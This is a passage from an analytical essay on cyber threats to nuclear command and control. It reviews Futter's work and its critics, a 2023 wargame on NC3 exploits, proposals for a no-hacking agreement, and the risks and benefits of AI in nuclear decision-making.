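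Elbridge Colby, then an analyst at the research organisation CNA, defended the board in The National Interest's *Cyberwar and the Nuclear Option*. He agreed that nobody should answer an attack on a bank or an oil refinery with nuclear weapons, but he had in mind an attack that made planes fall from the sky, cut off water and power, and killed many people. Such an attack might also cripple the conventional forces that Clarke and Andreasen wanted to retaliate with. If China or Russia knew that Washington had ruled out a nuclear response, they could coerce it by threatening a huge cyber attack. Colby added that keeping the option would not oblige a president to use it.

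Colby is persuasive about proportion, since an attack that killed as many people as a nuclear weapon would be just as serious if it were carried out by computer. Attribution is a bigger problem for his argument. He expects the attack to be so large that nobody could mistake it for anything else, but its size wouldn't show who had done it. Futter cites a simulated attack in 2010 in which American officials could not identify the country responsible and so had nobody to threaten.

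Colby also suggests that attacks on nuclear command systems could justify nuclear retaliation. This part of his policy could worsen the security dilemma, because an intrusion into those systems might be only spying and might kill nobody.

Futter's position is between the two sides but closer to the critics. He thinks linking nuclear weapons to cyber attacks currently brings few benefits and many problems, but he doesn't rule out a role for nuclear weapons if cyber attacks become far more destructive. A former British official told him "never say never", as long as the response was proportionate and the attacker's identity was certain.

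### A wargame with 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to test whether leaders who fear for their command system will strike first. The game had 580 players in 115 teams. More than half had at least fifteen years' professional experience, but only about one in six described themselves as nuclear experts.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour seized a disputed region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit, a way into the enemy's NC3 that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. They told other teams that the enemy had such an exploit against them. A third group had both the exploit and this vulnerability,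 and a fourth had neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% of teams did, and all of them had an exploit. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to put their forces on alert in that scenario. Many of their players said that doubts about their own weapons had made them more cautious.

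The exploit had the opposite effect. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. Many combined it with air strikes or other attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Players tended to trust the exploit more than they feared the vulnerability, although the researchers had described both in nearly identical, equally uncertain terms. Schneider and colleagues connect this to Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay's argument that a state that may soon lose its secret access has a reason to attack before that happens.

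These results count against Futter's claim that fear of disablement will push leaders to strike first. But they support his case against hacking other states' nuclear weapons, because the teams able to do so were the most aggressive. In the second scenario, teams used the exploit even though they were vulnerable to it themselves, which makes any agreement not to target NC3 seem less likely to work.

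Fear was still dangerous in one respect, because it led some vulnerable teams to give lower commanders the authority to launch, or to automate the decision, so that the enemy couldn't paralyse their forces. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful cyber attack on NC3. These teams were protecting positive control at the expense of negative control, as one would expect from the always/never dilemma.

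The game's designers made the exploit more powerful than they considered realistic. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 21% who used nuclear weapons were only about six teams. No opponent responded to the players' moves, so the game could not show how two sides react to each other in a security dilemma. Players had about three hours for the two scenarios, and none had to judge a missile warning in a few minutes. The study is therefore better evidence about a deliberate first strike than about a mistaken launch on warning.

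### Why the shape of the network matters

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that earlier writers overlooked how states build their nuclear networks. If most information passes through a few large hubs, an attacker who disables one can cripple the whole network. A network with many small parts and several routes between them can lose some of them and keep working. Whether nuclear and conventional forces share equipment also matters.

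A few hubs that serve only nuclear forces most tempt an adversary to launch a deliberate first strike, because it can be confident of the target and the damage. If conventional forces share those hubs, an adversary fighting a conventional war may attack them and unintentionally provoke a nuclear response. A shared network with many small parts is harder to cripple, but its complexity makes accidental nuclear use more likely. Separate networks with many parts are the safest, but also the most expensive and least efficient.

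Schneider thinks modern American warning sensors are so numerous and varied that losing any one would do little damage. An attacker would therefore have to disable many sensors to produce the gaps in the timeline above. But the sensors send their data to a few processing centres, and a hacker who altered the data there could make operators distrust everything they saw. Chinese planners may be creating a similar weakness. The Jamestown Foundation warns that their interest in merging data from different kinds of sensor could undermine the practice of checking one kind against another.

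The hubs from which leaders send orders would be the most tempting targets for a first strike, but Schneider considers them the hardest to reach. Schneider worries more about attacks that corrupt data, because they are both more likely and dangerous. This is a theory about systems whose details are mostly secret, and the wargame gives some reason to doubt it, since players who distrusted their own systems usually held back. Schneider acknowledges that people have so far been very cautious about false alarms. Distrust would be most dangerous once a government had put its forces on alert and authorized local commanders to fire, because a confused officer could then start a nuclear war that the government had decided against.

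## Futter's proposals, the reviews and the later work on AI

A confused officer is less dangerous if the missiles aren't ready to fire. In his 2016 paper, Futter suggests that nuclear-armed states might "perhaps even" lower the alert levels of their forces. He had reason to be tentative, since he expected the fear of hackers to push governments to raise them.

His other, more ordinary technical remedies are better firewalls and physical security, backup communications, and more careful training and screening of operators. Governments could also share good practice and information about terrorist threats. In his slides, Futter also proposes outside teams that would try to break into each state's systems, and a global centre to give early warning of cyber attacks.

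### Simple, secure and separate

Taheran reports that the book closes with three principles: nuclear systems should be simple, secure and separate. "Simple" means using only as much technology as the job needs. "Separate" means keeping nuclear weapons apart from other military systems. According to Rajeev Sabherwal, an Indian general who reviewed the book, this separation extends to sensors and planning.

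Simplicity may be the hardest of Futter's proposals to achieve. *Hacking Nuclear Weapons* (2018), a review on an engineering-ethics blog, points out that computer systems develop in the opposite direction. An average technician could understand and repair the old hard-wired equipment, but nobody will understand a modern replacement with many layers of hardware and software as well. Futter also expects governments to cite the cyber threat as a reason to modernise and diversify their arsenals, which would make them even more complex.

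The principles can also conflict. Backup communications make a network more secure but less simple. A network that is both simple and separate might consist of a few hubs that serve only nuclear forces. In Schneider's 2026 theory, that design is the most tempting target for a deliberate first strike, and the safest design, separate networks with many parts, isn't simple. Futter's advice on simplicity works better as a warning against unnecessary functions than as a rule about the number of parts. Even then, planners have to decide what is necessary, and they can argue for almost any upgrade by saying that it saves time.

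### An agreement not to hack nuclear command

The proposal closest to the book's thesis is an agreement between states not to target each other's NC3 by cyber means. Futter took the idea from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. He hoped it might lead to talks that also covered missile defences and fast conventional weapons. In 2019 he noted that no formal international agreement yet linked nuclear weapons and cyber operations. The United States and Russia had set up a cyber hotline in 2013, and a 2001 convention dealt with cybercrime.

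Verification is the most obvious obstacle. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but to check a promise not to hack they would have to examine either the suspect's hacking tools or the victim's command computers. No government is likely to let foreigners see either. Futter explains in the slides that a state deters others with nuclear weapons partly by letting them see its arsenal, whereas a cyber weapon has to stay secret. Paul Meyer, an arms-control specialist whom Futter quotes, says that states haven't set out clear strategies for cyber operations and that treaties take a long time to negotiate and adopt.

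States also have reasons to want access to NC3. Lindsay writes that adversaries can use it to gather intelligence in peacetime and to attack nuclear forces in wartime. If an agreement banned sabotage but allowed spying, a government that found an intruder still couldn't tell whether the other side had violated it. Banning both would be clearer, because any intrusion would be a violation, but each side would lose a way to learn whether the other was preparing to attack.

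Analysts believe that China's nuclear and conventional forces share some systems, and in 2016 Futter expected American modernisation to create more shared systems in the United States. In a conventional war, American hackers would want to cut the links to China's conventional missiles. If the agreement covered those links, it would protect conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, and a state could shield more of its forces by running their communications through its nuclear network. Excluding the links would leave some nuclear communications open to attack. Governments would probably have to separate their nuclear and conventional systems before they could agree on what was off limits.

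An agreement that nobody can fully verify could still do some good. Futter argues that identifying an attacker is usually a matter of time and forensic skill. A president with a few minutes to judge a missile warning can't trace an attack, but a government that finds foreign code in peacetime can spend months doing so. It would then have to decide whether to accuse the culprit, which would mean admitting that someone had broken into its nuclear command system. The players' readiness to use their exploits in the 2023 wargame suggests that the agreement would be weaker in war.

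### What the reviewers missed in the book

Reviewers mostly liked *Hacking the Bomb*. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, called it valuable in Foreign Affairs and highlighted its advice on simple, separate control systems. Raymond Dennis, a US Navy lieutenant writing in Proceedings, praised its range, which includes supply chains and maintenance as well as the weapons, and raised no objections. The extracts in Georgetown University Press's advertising are also favourable, though H-Diplo's reviewer said only that the book "has the potential to be a significant contribution".

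The reviewers disagreed about the book's tone. The Nonproliferation Review's critic credited Futter with avoiding the usual hyperbole about cyber threats. Sabherwal, who headed the Indian Army's Corps of Signals when he reviewed the book in 2019, thought that Futter had taken the film *WarGames* as a model and "attempted a similar sensationalism". The 2016 paper gives some support to both views, because its estimates of the danger shift.

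Sabherwal otherwise found the two main arguments well supported. He wanted primary data on cyber attacks against nuclear systems and other sensitive infrastructure, but accepted that its absence was understandable. Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Book Review of "Hacking the Bomb"*, similarly complained that Futter could not verify some of his arguments, because most documents on nuclear control systems are classified, as are states' cyber capabilities.

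Secrecy affects some of Futter's claims more than others. Public sources provide the known flaws and plausible route he needs to show that a break-in is possible. To show that one is likely, he would need to know how often attackers have tried and how far they got. Secrecy also weakens the other side's case, since the officials who told him that Trident was safe couldn't show him the evidence. It matters least for his warning about a norm of hacking the bomb, because much of that warning concerns how frightened governments behave, which researchers can study without classified documents.

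Futter made assumptions about how states would respond to cyber operations, and Sabherwal suggested checking them against case studies or in wargames. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer later ran such a wargame, and its results supported only some of Futter's assumptions.

Sabherwal also objected that the recommendations stayed mostly within the cyber field and gave nuclear policy-makers nothing concrete. That is a little harsh, because nuclear planners deal with both alert levels and the separation of nuclear from conventional command systems. The complaint about detail is fair, though, because Futter doesn't say in the 2016 paper which shared systems a government should separate first, how far it should lower its alert levels, or what it should give up to make these changes. Taheran likewise noted that the book's conclusion discusses its recommendations only briefly.

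The blog review raises a possibility that Futter's remedies hardly address. A hacker might threaten to disable all of a state's nuclear weapons unless it paid a ransom. Without a full test of its system, the government might be unable to prove the threat was empty, so a bluff could damage confidence in the system without any break-in. An agreement between governments wouldn't stop a criminal from trying this, and better defences would help only if leaders had good reason to trust them.

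Bandyopadhyay also criticized Futter for calling for global cyber-nuclear norms without supplying a "conclusive blueprint" for them. Bandyopadhyay thought the norms needed one, and that it should include a role for the United Nations.

### A partial blueprint

Futter (2019) had already answered some of this in *Managing the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. He proposed an "edifice" of smaller controls that governments could build from the bottom up instead of waiting for a single treaty. A government can begin alone, by hiring people to attack its own systems and by letting auditors criticise its weapons programmes, as the United States does with its Government Accountability Office. Several governments could exchange warnings of cyber attacks and agree to moratoria on attacking particular targets.

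Futter says the talks could start in the UN Conference on Disarmament or the UN's group of governmental experts on information security, or among smaller groups of states or private experts. He would ban attacks on certain targets instead of trying to limit "cyber-weapons", which avoids having to define the term. He also suggests that governments study together how a crisis could lead to nuclear use, for instance by playing out scenarios, so that they can agree on what to avoid even if they can't agree on which tools to ban.

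Futter's plan for reaching an agreement is sensible, but it lacks the terms that would make the agreement work. He doesn't specify which computers a ban would cover or what a victim could do about a violation. He calls the theft of nuclear secrets "unwelcome but inevitable", which suggests that spying on a command system might remain acceptable. If so, governments would still have to tell spies from saboteurs. He concedes that a convention against targeting nuclear weapons would be very difficult to monitor, and suggests as a fallback that states could publicly declare such attacks dangerous.

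Bandyopadhyay's complaint therefore still applies to the central rule, though less to the steps leading up to it. The domestic measures are the most practical part of the brief because a government can carry them out without trusting anyone else. They would make its own nuclear systems harder to break into, but would not stop it from breaking into other countries' systems.

### Hacking as one danger among many

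Futter widened his subject after 2019. *Towards a Third Nuclear Age* (Futter, 2021) divides nuclear history into three periods. The Soviet-American arms race dominated the first. During the second, after the Cold War, governments worried mainly about regional proliferation and terrorists. In the third, which Futter thinks is beginning, governments face new non-nuclear technologies, weaker arms control and renewed great-power rivalry. He admits that these divisions are historically imperfect and could be criticized as too Western, but thinks they help direct attention to present risks.

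Hacking has a smaller place in this scheme, as one of a long list of technologies that includes 3D printing, quantum computing, hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons. Futter argues that the danger comes from their combination. A state that worries about hackers may also worry about missile defences and precision weapons, and may fear for its ability to retaliate even if it could cope with any one of these threats alone. This is plausible, but it makes the original thesis harder to test, because hacking becomes one of several possible causes of any change in a state's forces.

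The wider scheme also makes his proposed agreement look less likely. Futter lists treaties that governments have abandoned or allowed to weaken, including the one that banned intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Those treaties covered weapons that inspectors could see, and states that won't keep them have even less reason to trust an agreement about computer code that no one can verify.

Futter and Zala (2024), in *The return of nuclear great power politics*, argue that Western officials and scholars misdirected their attention for almost thirty years, while American dominance seemed secure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials and scholars concentrated on "rogue" states and nuclear terrorism, and a broad agenda of "nuclear security" displaced the concern with nuclear war. Futter and Zala want attention to return to the great powers, though they add that many features of the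 war on terror years remain.

This changes the emphasis of Futter's earlier work more than its content. He always thought states were more capable than terrorists, and nothing in the new argument implies that terrorists are less eager to cause a launch. But the 2016 paper gave terrorists a leading part in enabling attacks, and a reader who accepts the 2024 paper will probably focus less on that danger and more on governments trying to disable each other's forces. This strengthens the warning against a norm of hacking the bomb, because that warning was always mainly about governments.

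In *The Global Third Nuclear Age*, Futter, Castelli and colleagues (2025) extend the inquiry to 20 countries, drawing on dozens of interviews and on non-English sources. They sort the countries into "Nuclear Traditionalists", "Technological Transformers", "Hedgers and Balancers" and "Activists and Protestors", and expect these groups to clash over the nuclear future.

PIR Center's *The Nuclear Article of Faith* (2025), a review from a Russian research organisation, calls the approach innovative but finds the method for assigning countries to groups unclear. It questions why the United States is a traditionalist when American policy changes with the party in power, and asks how a country could move from one group to another. It also calls the book extraordinarily idealistic. The objection about method is serious because a reader who can't tell why a country belongs to a group can't use the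 group to predict what it will do. Even as a rough description, the scheme suggests that a global ban on hacking NC3 would be hard to achieve, because the nine nuclear-armed states fall into three of the four groups. Israel is a transformer, Britain, China and India are hedgers, and the other five are traditionalists.

AI is only a small part of most of this work. It appears once in the slides on the book, in a list of technologies. In the 2019 brief, Futter argues that hacking is above all a human problem, because people write the code and fall for tricks, and adds in one sentence that AI could change this. In the 2021 paper, AI in nuclear planning comes first in the list of disruptive technologies, but he doesn't discuss it separately. The University of Leicester's *Nuclear expert cautions against unfamiliar new nuclear age* (2022), which announced two of his papers on disruptive technologies,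 is more specific and mentions AI in systems that detect, track and in some cases respond to a nuclear strike. The abstract of the 2024 paper doesn't mention AI, and the abstract of the 2025 book refers only to technological pressures in general.

### AI inside nuclear command

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement isn't binding, and neither side can easily check what software the other uses. In that respect it resembles Futter's proposed promise not to hack. But it is a much smaller concession, because few leaders would want to hand the decision to a machine anyway, whereas a promise not to hack means giving up a possible advantage over an enemy.

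Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomes the agreement between Biden and Xi but thinks it overshadows a harder problem. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is less worried about a machine giving the order than about AI shaping what leaders believe when they give it. As he describes it, the agreement covers authorising and executing a launch but not the information behind it. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States had promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, though they didn't mention AI.

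Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but he considered the use of AI in neighbouring systems all but certain. To see why that could matter, suppose that an image-recognition model mistakes decoys for missile launchers, and analysts in three offices use language models to write reports based on its count. An adviser who reads all three reports might think that three sources agree, when they all rely on the same wrong count. Two sensors that share a computer pose the same problem, except that here the adviser may not know that any computer was involved in the judgement.

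People under stress and short of time also tend to trust machines too much, and an enemy could exploit this by feeding false data to the models or faking a recording of a leader. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He is especially wary of AI agents, which can act across several networks without a person approving each step.

He judged the language models of 2025 too brittle, biased and opaque for such work. Newer models are much more capable, so the criticism that they are brittle is probably out of date. It is still hard to tell why a model reached a particular conclusion, and officers have more reason to stop checking a model's answers when it is nearly always right.

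AI could nevertheless give leaders more time. Shanahan accepts that it might improve early warning and track an adversary's forces more consistently. If software halved the time that officers need to assess the data and prepare a briefing, the president would have about five minutes instead of the two or three that Lewis allows. Software that recognised a false alarm early would help even more, because nobody would need to wake the president.

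The extra minutes would disappear if officers had to check the software's answer by hand, or if commanders used the speed to act sooner. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that people would keep authority over those decisions. Acceleration leaves commanders more time to think if it shortens the briefing, but not if it shortens the decision itself.

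AI could also take away far more decision time than the few minutes it saves on briefing leaders. Shanahan warns that if an adversary's AI could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers, a government would be less sure it could retaliate, and the incentive to strike first would grow. Leaders who could have waited out an attack would again have to decide before impact. He concludes that the risks of speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing human involvement probably outweigh the benefits, though he sees clear value and little risk in using AI for work such as warhead safety.

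Futter's three principles apply quite well to AI, even though he wrote them for ordinary software. A model whose reasoning nobody can follow is hard to reconcile with simplicity, and keeping nuclear and conventional networks apart would limit how far its errors could spread. But separation works only on machines, so an officer who has read an AI-written assessment on an ordinary computer can still repeat it in a briefing.
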